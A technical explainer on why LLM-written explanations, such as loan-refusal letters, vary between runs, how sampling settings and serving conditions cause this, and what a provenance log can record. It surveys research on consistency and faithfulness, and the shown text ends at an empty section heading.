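# Provenance of LLM-generated explanations: why the text varies between runs and what a log can record

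## How a language model writes an explanation, and what it means to trace one

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Organisations use LLMs to answer questions and, increasingly, to write explanations, such as why a bank refused a loan, why a housing agency turned down a family, or why a fact-checking program rated a claim as false. A model that receives the same request twice often produces two different explanations, and neither shows which inputs led to it. This hardly matters in casual use, but it matters a good deal when a customer wants to contest a refusal, or when an auditor asks eight months later where a particular sentence came from. The auditor needs the text's provenance, a record of the inputs, systems and steps that produced it.

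### From prompt to text

Everything a model receives is the prompt, which usually includes instructions that the user never typed. Software cuts the prompt into tokens: words or pieces of words, the units in which a model reads and writes. The tokens go through the network in one pass, layer after layer, and the pass ends in a list of numbers that encodes the whole text so far. A last layer converts this list into logits, one raw score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, in the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

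p(t) = exp(zₜ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / T)

Here zₜ is the logit of token t, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. The software picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and repeats the steps with the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

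*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. A random draw therefore picks "cat" about two times in three and "ball" about one time in four. If it picks "ball", every later step starts from a text that contains "ball". A 200-word letter takes about 250 to 300 such steps, and a different token near the beginning can change all the text after it. For example, once a refusal letter contains "because your income", the rest of the sentence has to be about income.

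The model writes an explanation of a decision through the same loop it uses to write a recipe, and no step in that loop looks up why the decision was made. The real reasons can influence the text only if they are in the prompt or if the model's own computation produced the decision.

Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual way to get the right material into the prompt. A lender's credit policy, for example, is missing from the model's training data or appears there only in an outdated form, so a separate program searches the policy and copies the relevant parts into the prompt. In advance, the program splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It stores the embeddings in a retrieval index. When a question comes in, the program computes the question's embedding, finds the nearest passages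 (three, say) and adds them to the prompt beside the question and the instructions. The model then generates its answer token by token as before, but it cannot use any passage that the search did not retrieve.

### Three kinds of explanation

People use "explanation" for several different products of this loop, and how to trace one depends on which product is meant.

A model may explain its own answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts such systems by the order in which they generate things. With x for the input, y for the answer and e for the explanation, the orders are:

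- answer first: y ∼ p(y | x), then e ∼ p(e | x, y)
- explanation first: e ∼ p(e | x), then y ∼ p(y | x, e)
- both together: (e, y) ∼ p(e, y | x)

When the model gives its answer first, the explanation comes too late to influence it and may be a rationalisation that merely fits. An explanation written first can influence the answer, but it may not. Sun therefore distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent and convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect the reasoning that led to the answer. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so researchers test for faithfulness indirectly. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls this kind of explanation "questionably faithful" and warns against treating the output of a single run as definitive evidence either way.

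Sometimes another system makes the decision, and the language model only puts it into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this for refused credit. A conventional statistical model predicts the risk, and a method called SHAP estimates how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the prediction. The language model receives a description of the data, a note on what SHAP values mean, the applicant's profile alongside figures for accepted applicants, the three most influential facts, and instructions on what to write. In one example, the letter gives the predicted risk as 70% and the main obstacle as the length of the loan, which was 48 months against an average of about 18 among approved applicants. A reader with access to the SHAP values, which are computed outside the language model, can check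 the letter against them, but the check is only as good as SHAP's account of the risk model. In other deployments, the language model gets much less information. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) includes a test condition in which models see the request and the decision but not the rules, so they can only guess which rule applied.

The last kind is an answer drawn from retrieved documents, as when a customer asks how much debt is too much and the model replies from the lender's policy. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, point out that a citation in such an answer does not establish that the source supports the statement. Even if it does, the model may have produced the statement from what it learned in training, without relying on the source.

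### A refused loan

The following invented case mixes these kinds, as real systems do. A customer of a US lender applies for a $12,000 loan over 48 months. The customer file shows a monthly income of $4,000, monthly debt payments of $1,720 (43% of income), two late payments in the past year and eight months in the current job. A scoring program, which is not a language model, computes a score of 588 from the late payments, the debt share and the customer's credit card balances. The lender refuses every application that scores below 620.

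An assistant built on a language model then writes to the customer. Its software searches the credit policy and retrieves three passages. Passage A counts debt payments above 40% of income against an application. Passage B does the same for late payments in the past twelve months, and passage C for less than a year in the current job. Passage C comes from a chapter for loan officers who decide cases by hand, and the scoring program has no input for time in a job. The software puts the file, the score and the passages into a prompt. The lender sends the prompt to a company that hosts the model, which returns a 200-word letter. The letter gives the late payments and the short time in the current job as the two reasons for the refusal.

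Banks are already trying out related tasks. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste Bank that checks corporate loan applications against lending policy and justifies each verdict. The main policy document has 90 numbered paragraphs, refers to 38 other documents and, like the bank's other policies, changes regularly. A lender's assistant would have to draw on similar material. The prototype goes through the policy paragraph by paragraph instead of retrieving a few passages, and it advises the bank's reviewers rather than writing to customers.

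The second reason in the invented letter is a legal problem as well as a technical one. Under an American rule that goes back to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state the "principal reasons" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adds in its official interpretation that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the bureau thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. By that standard, the applicant's time in the current job does not belong in the letter, even though it is true. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models that assess mortgage applications,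 notes that the drafters of the regulation had in mind notices that lenders write themselves. By its account, policy has not yet settled whether lenders must be able to trace each reason that a model gives back to something in the applicant's file.

### What the text depends on

Everything that can make one letter differ from another fits into one formula:

text = F(prompt, random draws; model, serving setup; other requests in the batch)

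It simplifies a formula from *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that makes model servers give repeatable results. The arguments before the first semicolon are specific to the single request. Those in the middle stay the same for days or weeks. They are the model's code and weights, and the serving setup (the server software, the type and number of processors, and the operator's settings). The final argument changes from moment to moment because a server computes many customers' requests together, in a group called a batch.

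Strangers' requests can affect a letter about a loan, and the effect is measurable. Xin and colleagues ran a widely used server program, SGLang, on 1,319 school-level maths problems, changed only how busy the server was, and got a different answer on 33 of them. A similar formula in *CoRun* (2026) splits this argument further, into which requests run together, the request's position in the batch, and the order in which the requests arrived. *CoRun* states that its guarantee of repeatability does not extend to a different processor architecture, a different number format or new versions of the kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor (GPU).

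The prompt is not a basic ingredient either. In the loan case it has a formula of its own:

prompt = G(instructions, customer file, score; retrieval index, order of the passages)

The customer sees only the letter and whatever part of the file they supplied. The lender sees more, but several arguments of F are available only to the company that hosts the model.

| Argument | In the loan case | Who can see it |
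|---|---|---|
| Instructions, file, score | the lender's template, the customer's data, 588 | the lender; the customer in part |
| Order of the passages | A, B, C | the lender, if its software stores the prompt |
| Retrieval index | the embeddings of the credit policy on that day | the lender, if it keeps a dated copy |
| Random draws | one draw for each token | the host; the lender can at most set a seed, the starting number for the draws |
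| Model | the weights behind a product name | the host; the lender sees the name |
| Serving setup | server software, type and number of GPUs | the host |
| Other requests in the batch | whatever other clients sent at that moment | the host, and only briefly unless it keeps a log |

### Entities, activities and agents

A record of these arguments can use the vocabulary in *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The vocabulary is general enough to cover physical objects as well as data, and it has three basic terms. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains that a PROV agent may be a person or a piece of software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

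In the loan case, the customer file, the score, the three passages, the prompt and the letter are entities. Scoring, retrieval, assembling the prompt and generating the text are activities. The lender and the host are agents, and the scoring program can be recorded as one too. Because an entity is defined by its "fixed aspects", a thing that changes can be recorded as more than one entity. In W3C's example, someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, and a record may treat the car before the trip and the car after it as two entities. Likewise, passage B in March and passage B after a revision in June are two entities, even if both have the same title and paragraph number. A log that records only "passage B" therefore does not identify an entity in this sense.

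PROV also names the relations between these things. The generation activity *used* the prompt, and the letter *was generated by* that activity. A third relation, *was derived from*, may or may not hold between the letter and passage A. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Passage A, on debt payments, may well be like that paint, since it was in the prompt but doesn't show up in the letter's reasons. Derivation requires that the used thing influenced the new one, and W3C deliberately doesn't specify how to establish that. This is the hard part for language models, because it takes evidence about what happened between prompt and text, while usage and generation can be logged with careful bookkeeping.

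In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance for systems that use tools and memory, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. They observe that a false item in a system's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it.

### Three questions about one letter

Someone who wants the lender to account for its letter might be asking whether the lender can produce the same text again, whether it can trace the text to its inputs, or whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that the factors it states are the ones that produced the refusal. The letter shows why a good answer to one of these questions doesn't count as progress on the others.

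Suppose the lender and the host have kept everything, restore every argument of F and run the request again. They get exactly the same letter. It still attributes the decision to the eight months in the current job, although the scoring program has no input for that. The rerun reproduces the error but doesn't show where it came from, because the result would be identical whichever passage prompted the sentence.

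To find that out, someone has to change an input. The lender could remove passage C from the prompt, run the request several times with and without it, and check whether the sentence about the job disappears. Ozturk and Aydiner say that evidence of reliance requires this kind of intervention. In a small test of their own system, they changed a value in a source, and the new value appeared in all five answers. They report this as a partial observation, and five cases on one system can't support much more. If the sentence about the job does disappear along with passage C, the lender has traced it correctly, but the letter is still unfaithful to the decision. The trace also shows how the mistake happened. The search retrieved a rule for loan officers, and the model used it to explain a decision that the rule hadn't affected.

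A letter can also be faithful when no one can reproduce it. On another afternoon, with fresh random draws, the assistant might have given the late payments and the debt share as the reasons. Both went into the score, and if they did the most to lower it, that letter would be faithful even if nobody had stored the prompt, the seed or the policy version needed to produce it again or show what it rests on. A lender may also have a complete record of a letter but be unable to generate it again because the host has since withdrawn the model. The record is still useful. Ozturk and Aydiner distinguish checking a record, which can give the same result each time, from generating the answer again, which may not. They add that a complete and signed record can describe a wrong answer.

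Of the three, faithfulness is the hardest to treat as a yes-or-no matter, even when the scoring program is open to inspection. Shanklin and colleagues show this with an applicant who has four weaknesses. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard attribution method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Ranking the weaknesses by how much correcting each one alone would lower the score instead puts credit history and credit use first, because correcting either removes the full 4 points. Both rankings describe the scoring program accurately, and the reasons in the applicant's letter depend on which one the lender uses.

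A faithful reason also doesn't always help the person who receives it. Arunkumar V describes a family whose application for public housing fails on two independent grounds, assets above $100,000 and ownership of a suitable home. A model's explanation cited only the assets. That reason was true and based on a correct reading of the rules, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused because of the home.

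## Temperature and random sampling

Random sampling can make the lender's assistant give different reasons for the same refusal, even when the prompt and model are the same and no other customers are using the server. The likelihood of this depends on how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, which the operator can adjust with the temperature.

### What temperature does to the probabilities

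Suppose the model has written "We refused your application because of your", and only three tokens can follow: "late" (payments), "short" (time in the job) and "high" (debt payments). Their logits are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The softmax, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T), turns them into probabilities.

At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65. They add up to 13.52, so the probability of "late" is 7.39 / 13.52, or 0.55. At T = 0.5 the software doubles every logit before it takes the exponentials, and at T = 2 it halves them.

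| Temperature | "late" | "short" | "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Dividing one probability by another shows what is going on, because the sum cancels out:

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T)

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits divided by the temperature. The logit for "late" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "short", which makes "late" 2.7 times as likely at T = 0.5, 1.6 times at T = 1 and 1.3 times at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit and the top token's probability approaches 1, which is greedy decoding. Software handles T = 0 as a special case because the formula would divide by zero. The tokens keep the same order at every temperature, so "late" is always the most probable, but at T = 2 the software picks another token more than half the time.

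High temperatures also raise the chance of drawing a token that makes no sense, because they flatten the distribution over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which uses a language model to simulate demand for nappies, the responses became erratic and nonsensical above a temperature of 1.8.

### Top-k and top-p

Grover (2025), citing earlier research in *Reliability Under Randomness*, notes that text can degenerate even at T = 1 because the software occasionally draws a token from the long tail of very improbable ones. Operators therefore often cut off the tail before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases, the software sets the other probabilities to zero and divides each remaining one by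 the sum of those it kept.

With k = 2 and T = 1, "high" is removed. The probability of "late" rises to 0.55 / 0.88, or 0.62, and that of "short" rises to 0.38. With p = 0.9 instead, all three tokens remain, because the first two add up to only 0.88. At T = 0.5 the first two add up to 0.96, so the same top-p setting removes "high" if the software applies the temperature first. A log that records only the temperature or only the top-p setting therefore doesn't contain enough information to determine the probabilities.

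Either method removes the randomness only if it leaves a single token. Setting k = 1 always does that. A top-p of 0.2 does so here because "late" alone has a probability above 0.2, but it would leave several tokens at a point where no token's probability reached 0.2.

### What a seed fixes

To draw a token, the software can lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At T = 1, "late" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.55, "short" the stretch from 0.55 to 0.88, and "high" the rest. A random number generator supplies a number, say 0.60, and the software picks the token whose stretch contains it, in this case "short". The generator is pseudorandom. It computes its numbers from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence.

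The seed does not affect the stretches. If the operator lowers the temperature to 0.5, the stretch for "late" extends to 0.71 and the draw of 0.60 picks "late". The same draw also picks "late" if the word's logit rises from 2.0 to 2.25, because its stretch then ends at 0.61. An edited prompt or a new model version can easily move a logit that far. Rounding on the server moves logits much less, but enough to change which word is picked when a draw falls close to a boundary. It can also make outputs differ at temperature zero, where there are no draws.

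Once the two runs have picked different tokens, they apply the same random numbers to different probabilities, so the shared seed no longer keeps their outputs the same. A stored seed therefore helps only someone who can also restore the logits and the sampling settings. The settings in a request may also differ from those actually applied. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, states in documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) that its reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but that the setting has no effect.

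### How two runs come apart

Two runs with different seeds draw independently. The first picks "late" with probability 0.55 and so does the second, so both pick it with probability 0.55². The same goes for the other tokens, and adding up gives the chance that the two runs agree:

P(same token) = Σᵢ pᵢ²

For the three tokens this is 0.57 at T = 0.5, 0.42 at T = 1 and 0.36 at T = 2.

Two whole letters are identical only if the runs agree at every step. If cₜ is the chance of agreement at step t, given that the texts have been identical up to there, then

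P(same text) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on using language models to probe software for weaknesses, gives an upper bound on the probability that two runs agree. If each decision repeats with probability at most κ, where κ < 1, then two runs with L decisions agree throughout with probability at most κᴸ. The analysis was prompted by two customers who had each scanned unchanged code twice and received different numbers of findings.

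In a real text most of the factors are close to 1. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) measured the entropy at more than a million token positions in Qwen3-8B's solutions to competition maths problems, sampled at T = 1. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the positions, which corresponds to one token having roughly 99.9% of the probability. The tokens at these positions were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The entropy was above 0.672 at 20% of the positions, which is about the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. The tokens with the highest entropy included "however", "suppose" and "because", which often determine how the argument continues.

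A few such choices make an exact repeat very unlikely. Suppose a letter of 250 tokens contains 20 choices at 60/40 and the other 230 tokens are certain. Two runs agree on any one choice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and on all 20 with probability 0.52²⁰, or about one in 480,000.

*Agentic Security* concludes that taking decisions away from the sampler improves repeatability far more than lowering the temperature does. This holds for moderate temperature changes, but not close to zero. Halving the temperature turns each 60/40 choice into 69/31 and raises the chance that two letters match to one in 66,000, whereas a template that settled ten of the 20 choices in advance would raise it to one in 690. At T = 0.1, however, the choices become 98/2, and two letters match about half the time.

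After the first mismatch, the two runs continue from different texts, so a single token can change the outcome. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) traced this in GPT-3.5, now an old model, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. At each token of a base answer, they swapped in the likely alternatives, had the model finish the text many times, and recorded how the final answers shifted. For one question, the correct answer (the actress Robin Tunney) remained the most likely until the 34th token, where the probability suddenly moved to a wrong one (Mia Sara). Some of the tokens that changed the outcome were punctuation marks.

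Many other differences are harmless. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that entropy may be high only because the model has split its probability between near-equivalents, such as "company" and "company's". Two letters can differ in most of their wording and still give the same reasons, so the chance of an identical text is a poor measure of how often the reasons change.

### Effects on decisions and labels

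Refusals of harmful requests are easier to compare across runs than letters, because each response can be recorded as a single label. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from two standard test collections to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) with five seeds per temperature, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

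Stability here is the share of the five responses to a request that carry its most common label. Mean stability fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. The share of requests whose five responses did not all get the same label rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. Sampling can't explain the 7.8%, because greedy decoding makes no random draws. Larsen attributes this to variation in the server's arithmetic and to the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. The increase is a better measure of sampling's effect, and it varied considerably between models. The share rose from 5.1% to 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 4.9% to 12.6% for Gemma 3 12B.

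Stability also depended on the type of request. Across all 20 runs of Llama 3.1 8B, requests involving copyright had a mean stability of 0.57, compared with 0.99 for requests about self-harm, which the model refused almost every time. If explanations behave similarly, a letter about an applicant with one overwhelming weakness should vary less than a letter about an applicant with three weaknesses of similar weight.

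Models differ just as much when they classify texts. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) had models judge how innovative app updates were and how original the ideas in product reviews were, and ran each task three times. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, Mistral Large's consistency fell from 0.973 to 0.828 on the updates and from 0.911 to 0.611 on the reviews. GPT-4.1's consistency on the updates barely changed (0.970 to 0.968). Higher temperatures did not improve accuracy. At 2.0, the outputs often differed so much from the required format that the researchers couldn't find a label in them.

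*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), a paper from IBM, reports the test closest to the loan letter. Models answered questions about three large US banks using passages retrieved from the banks' annual reports, and an answer counted as a repeat only if every character matched. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B, gave identical answers in all 16 runs at temperature 0. At 0.2, which most users would consider low, the rates were 56% and 88%. Database queries written by the same models stayed identical, probably because there are few ways to write the same query. Sixteen runs give only rough estimates, however. When Qwen2.5-7B handled four requests at a time instead of one, its rate at 0.2 was 94%.

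When a model takes several actions to reach an answer, those actions can also differ between runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 questions at temperature 0.7. The models had to search for documents and read them to answer. Ten runs on one question produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. On half of the questions, Llama's runs first differed at the second action.

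Several other studies report that temperature makes hardly any difference to average results. *GYROval* (2026) finds no significant change in any of eleven models' scores on cultural values between temperature 0 and the vendor-recommended setting. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), four recent models answered 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1, and the share with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point. Grover found that Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy on short arithmetic problems was 30.4% with greedy decoding and 30.3% at temperature 1.

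This is consistent with the results on repeated runs, because a model can get one question right on Monday and a different one right on Tuesday with the same average accuracy. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Trust*, measured accuracy and variation between runs on the same task, with five runs at each temperature. They found that fewer outputs differed at lower temperatures, but that temperature had no clear connection with accuracy. A lender could test its assistant on a thousand past refusals, find the same average quality at every temperature, and still send one customer a letter that would have given different reasons on another run.

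Average scores can also fall when sampling is more random. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested models on science and maths questions that required written reasoning. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 78.5% with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, and 75.9% with a temperature of 1 and no truncation. The same model without training to follow instructions fell from 78.0% to 63.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to this training, which they say concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so that a higher temperature has fewer plausible alternatives to promote. The protection is only partial, as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also trained to follow instructions but still fell from 63.0% to 50.5%.

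### Why operators sample anyway

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the best text because it can't reach a solution that needs a less probable token along the way. Qwen3-8B solved fewer maths problems when Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature only at high-entropy positions, where several tokens are plausible, and more when they raised it there. Raising it at the other positions helped much less and could produce nonsense.

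Sampling also lets a user compare several attempts. Earlier work that Mehta cites found that a majority vote over sampled answers raised accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points on single-turn reasoning problems. In Mehta's own multi-step tasks, a vote over three runs added at most 2 points, because an early wrong action tends to lead every run to the same wrong answer. Disagreement between runs was more useful as a warning that an answer might be wrong. When three of the models answered only if three runs agreed, they were right 87 to 88% of the time, 6 to 14 points more often than in single runs. However, they left about four in ten questions unanswered. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was only about 1 point.

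Some uses need varied output. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) uses language models as stand-ins for people in business experiments. The models' answers clustered on a few options, while people's answers were spread widely. Raising the temperature narrowed the difference.

Temperature 0 seems suitable for a letter to a loan customer, which doesn't need variety, but it can hide how close the model came to writing something else. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) avoids the setting for this reason when it has models label texts. If a label comes back every time at temperature 0, the input may strongly support it, or the decoding may have hidden a close second. Greedy decoding writes "late" whether that token has a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. Samples at T = 1 would reveal the difference, and so would the token probabilities if the host discloses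 them. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, the model's stated choices at T = 1 and its underlying probabilities had nearly the same mean over 1,000 runs, but the choices varied far more, so estimating the mean from the probabilities takes fewer runs.

The lender could send the customer a letter written with greedy decoding and sample a few more for its own checks. Each extra letter takes about as much computation to generate as the first. Voting is also harder with letters than with answers to a maths problem. Hardly any two letters will be identical, so a person or program first has to reduce each one to the reasons it gives. If the vote decides which letter goes out, the lender can explain that choice later only if it has kept the letters it didn't send.

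## How much explanations differ from run to run

A lender that wants to know how much its letters vary has to compare the reasons in them, because the same reasons can be worded differently, and a different reason can change only one phrase in an otherwise nearly identical letter.

### New wording, new reasons or a new decision

| What changes | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "because of two late payments and your short time in your current job" | "because you paid late twice and have only been with your employer for eight months" |
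| Reasons | late payments, short time in the job | late payments, high debt payments |
| Decision | the lender refuses the loan | the lender offers $8,000 instead of $12,000 |

Changes in wording rarely matter to the customer, but changes in the reasons do, because they can affect what the customer does next. Someone who reads about the job may wait four months and reapply, while someone who reads about debt may pay off a credit card first. In the invented case, a rerun can't change the decision, because the scoring program made it and the score of 588 is always below the cutoff of 620. The letter could still misreport the decision, for example by offering a smaller loan that nobody approved. If the lender let a language model decide, the decision could also change between runs.

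Changes of decision are the easiest to count. *LUMOS* (2026) counts them in multiple-choice questions by collecting 11 answers to each, one from greedy decoding and ten sampled at temperature 1. Its score is the share of answers that match the most common one, as in Larsen's study of refusals. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered questions about healthcare cases on five- and seven-point scales, ten times per condition. The median configuration gave its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question.

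Other medical tasks show less variation. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), Gemini and ChatGPT never changed their diagnoses when given the same 52 invented cases repeatedly. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that models without a reasoning stage classified about 91% of hospital discharge summaries the same way in every run, compared with about 84% for reasoning models. None of these figures covers the reasons the models gave for their answers.

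### Measuring the difference between two explanations

The most common measure for whole texts is embedding similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of two explanations. It equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way. This works on any text without preparation, but it mostly captures whether two texts are about the same subject. Two 200-word refusal letters will score high even if one gives the applicant's job as the reason and the other gives the applicant's debt. The score can also be low when the content is the same but the style differs.

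Andersson and Wang (2026), in *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, therefore added two other checks when they compared 240 explanations from three models. They coded the structure of 120 of them, such as whether each one compared the answer with alternatives, and asked people and a language model to judge selected pairs. Explanations with similar meanings could still have different structures, and the human and machine judges did not always agree.

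A more direct method reduces each letter to the set of factors it cites and computes the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared factors divided by the number that appear in either letter. For {late payments, job} and {late payments, debt} it is 1/3. The index ignores order, and it treats "two late payments" and "a long history of late payments" as the same factor. It also depends on judgments by whoever lists the factors, such as whether "high debt" and "low income for your obligations" are one factor or two.

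Rank agreement applies when an explanation orders its factors. Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of factors and d is the difference between a factor's two ranks. With more than two runs, researchers average over all pairs, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does for a method that marks the regions of an image behind a classification. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) instead compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives the top of the list more weight.

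Suppose one run ranks late payments first, then the job, debt and card balances, and a second run swaps two adjacent factors. The letter names only the top two factors. The table uses the rank-biased overlap (RBO) weights from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

| Factors that swap places | Spearman | RBO | Effect on the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.80 | 0.75 | same two reasons, other order |
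| 2nd and 3rd | 0.80 | 0.91 | debt replaces the job |
| 3rd and 4th | 0.80 | 0.95 | none |

Spearman's correlation is the same for all the swaps. RBO differs between them, but it is lowest for a swap that only reverses the two reasons, while the swap the customer would care about most scores 0.91.

These similarity scores need a baseline. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) turned 750 diagnoses written by five models into graphs of symptoms, candidate diagnoses and the links between them, then scored how similar the graphs were. Graphs from clinically similar cases averaged 0.475 and graphs from dissimilar cases 0.472. Patel got 0.466 after shuffling the labels at random, so the scores of about 0.47 don't show moderate agreement. About 89% of the score came from the form of the graphs and about 0.3% from shared symptoms and diagnoses. Extracting a graph twice from the same text gave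 a similarity of only 0.825, or 0.593 when a different model did the second extraction. If a lender measures a similarity of 0.8 between two letters, it can't interpret that score without knowing what its method gives for one letter processed twice.

### Repeated runs of the same request

Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, gave the model DeepSeek the same published paper and the same 44 questions eight times, each time in a new conversation. The paper described a computer simulation of a shop, and the questions asked about its use of data. The mean embedding similarity over all 28 pairs of runs and all questions was 0.664. The averages for the pairs all lay between 0.631 and 0.700, so no run stood out, and similarity varied much more with the type of question.

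| Type of question | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Factual (one question, the paper's reference) | 0.921 |
| Descriptive ("what", "which") | 0.750 |
| Evaluative (how good is the reporting?) | 0.586 |
| Explanatory ("why", "explain") | 0.551 |

Siebers and Frantz suggest that the answer to a "what" question sits in an identifiable part of the paper, while a "why" question leaves the model to build its own account. Answers to "why" questions also varied more when they compared four different models. A customer who asks why the lender refused a loan is therefore asking the type of question whose answers are less stable. But the test covers only one paper, and embedding similarity can't show how much of the gap comes from changed reasons and how much from freer wording. Siebers and Frantz treat the scores as a coarse indicator of topical overlap.

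In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025) had a model summarise the same interview with a researcher ten times in a structured form, then checked the summaries for particular statements. The main sections stayed the same, but a limitation the researcher had mentioned appeared in only seven of the ten summaries. If a reason has a 70% chance of appearing in each explanation, two explanations will differ on whether they include it 42% of the time. Seven out of ten is a rough estimate. Even if all ten runs had used identical settings, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%, and Rafi and colleagues also varied the temperature between runs. They report that low temperatures gave more consistent summaries but sometimes lost nuance.

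Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *LIFT*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to predict which truck trips carried a high risk of a forward collision, and gave it a summary of 299 research papers on truck safety. The model then named the main factors behind each risky trip, and they ranked the factors by how often it named them. They repeated this ten times at each of several temperatures. At 1.0, the counts for the top factors, which included swings in the truck's speed and in the speed of surrounding traffic, overlapped so much that their order was unstable. The order became steadier as the temperature fell towards 0.01, but the model also named fewer different factors. Hu and colleagues chose 0.5.

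Asking for an explanation can change how much the answers vary. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models what probability they assign to 11 expressions such as "very unlikely" and "almost certain". Each model answered ten times with only a number and ten times with a number and a short reason. Asking for a reason usually reduced the variation within a model, although it increased the differences between models.

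The exceptions had different causes. Several large models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, varied much more on "possible" when they had to give a reason. People also disagree about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%, so asking for a reason may have brought out a real ambiguity. GPT-5.4-nano interpreted "impossible" inconsistently, with some answers near zero, others at 50%, and at least one at 90% because it reversed the scale. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, sometimes estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt. Petridis and colleagues asked for the number before the reason, so if a model followed this order and did no reasoning beforehand, its stated reason could not have affected the number. The different output format may explain part of the change.

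### The same decision with different reasons

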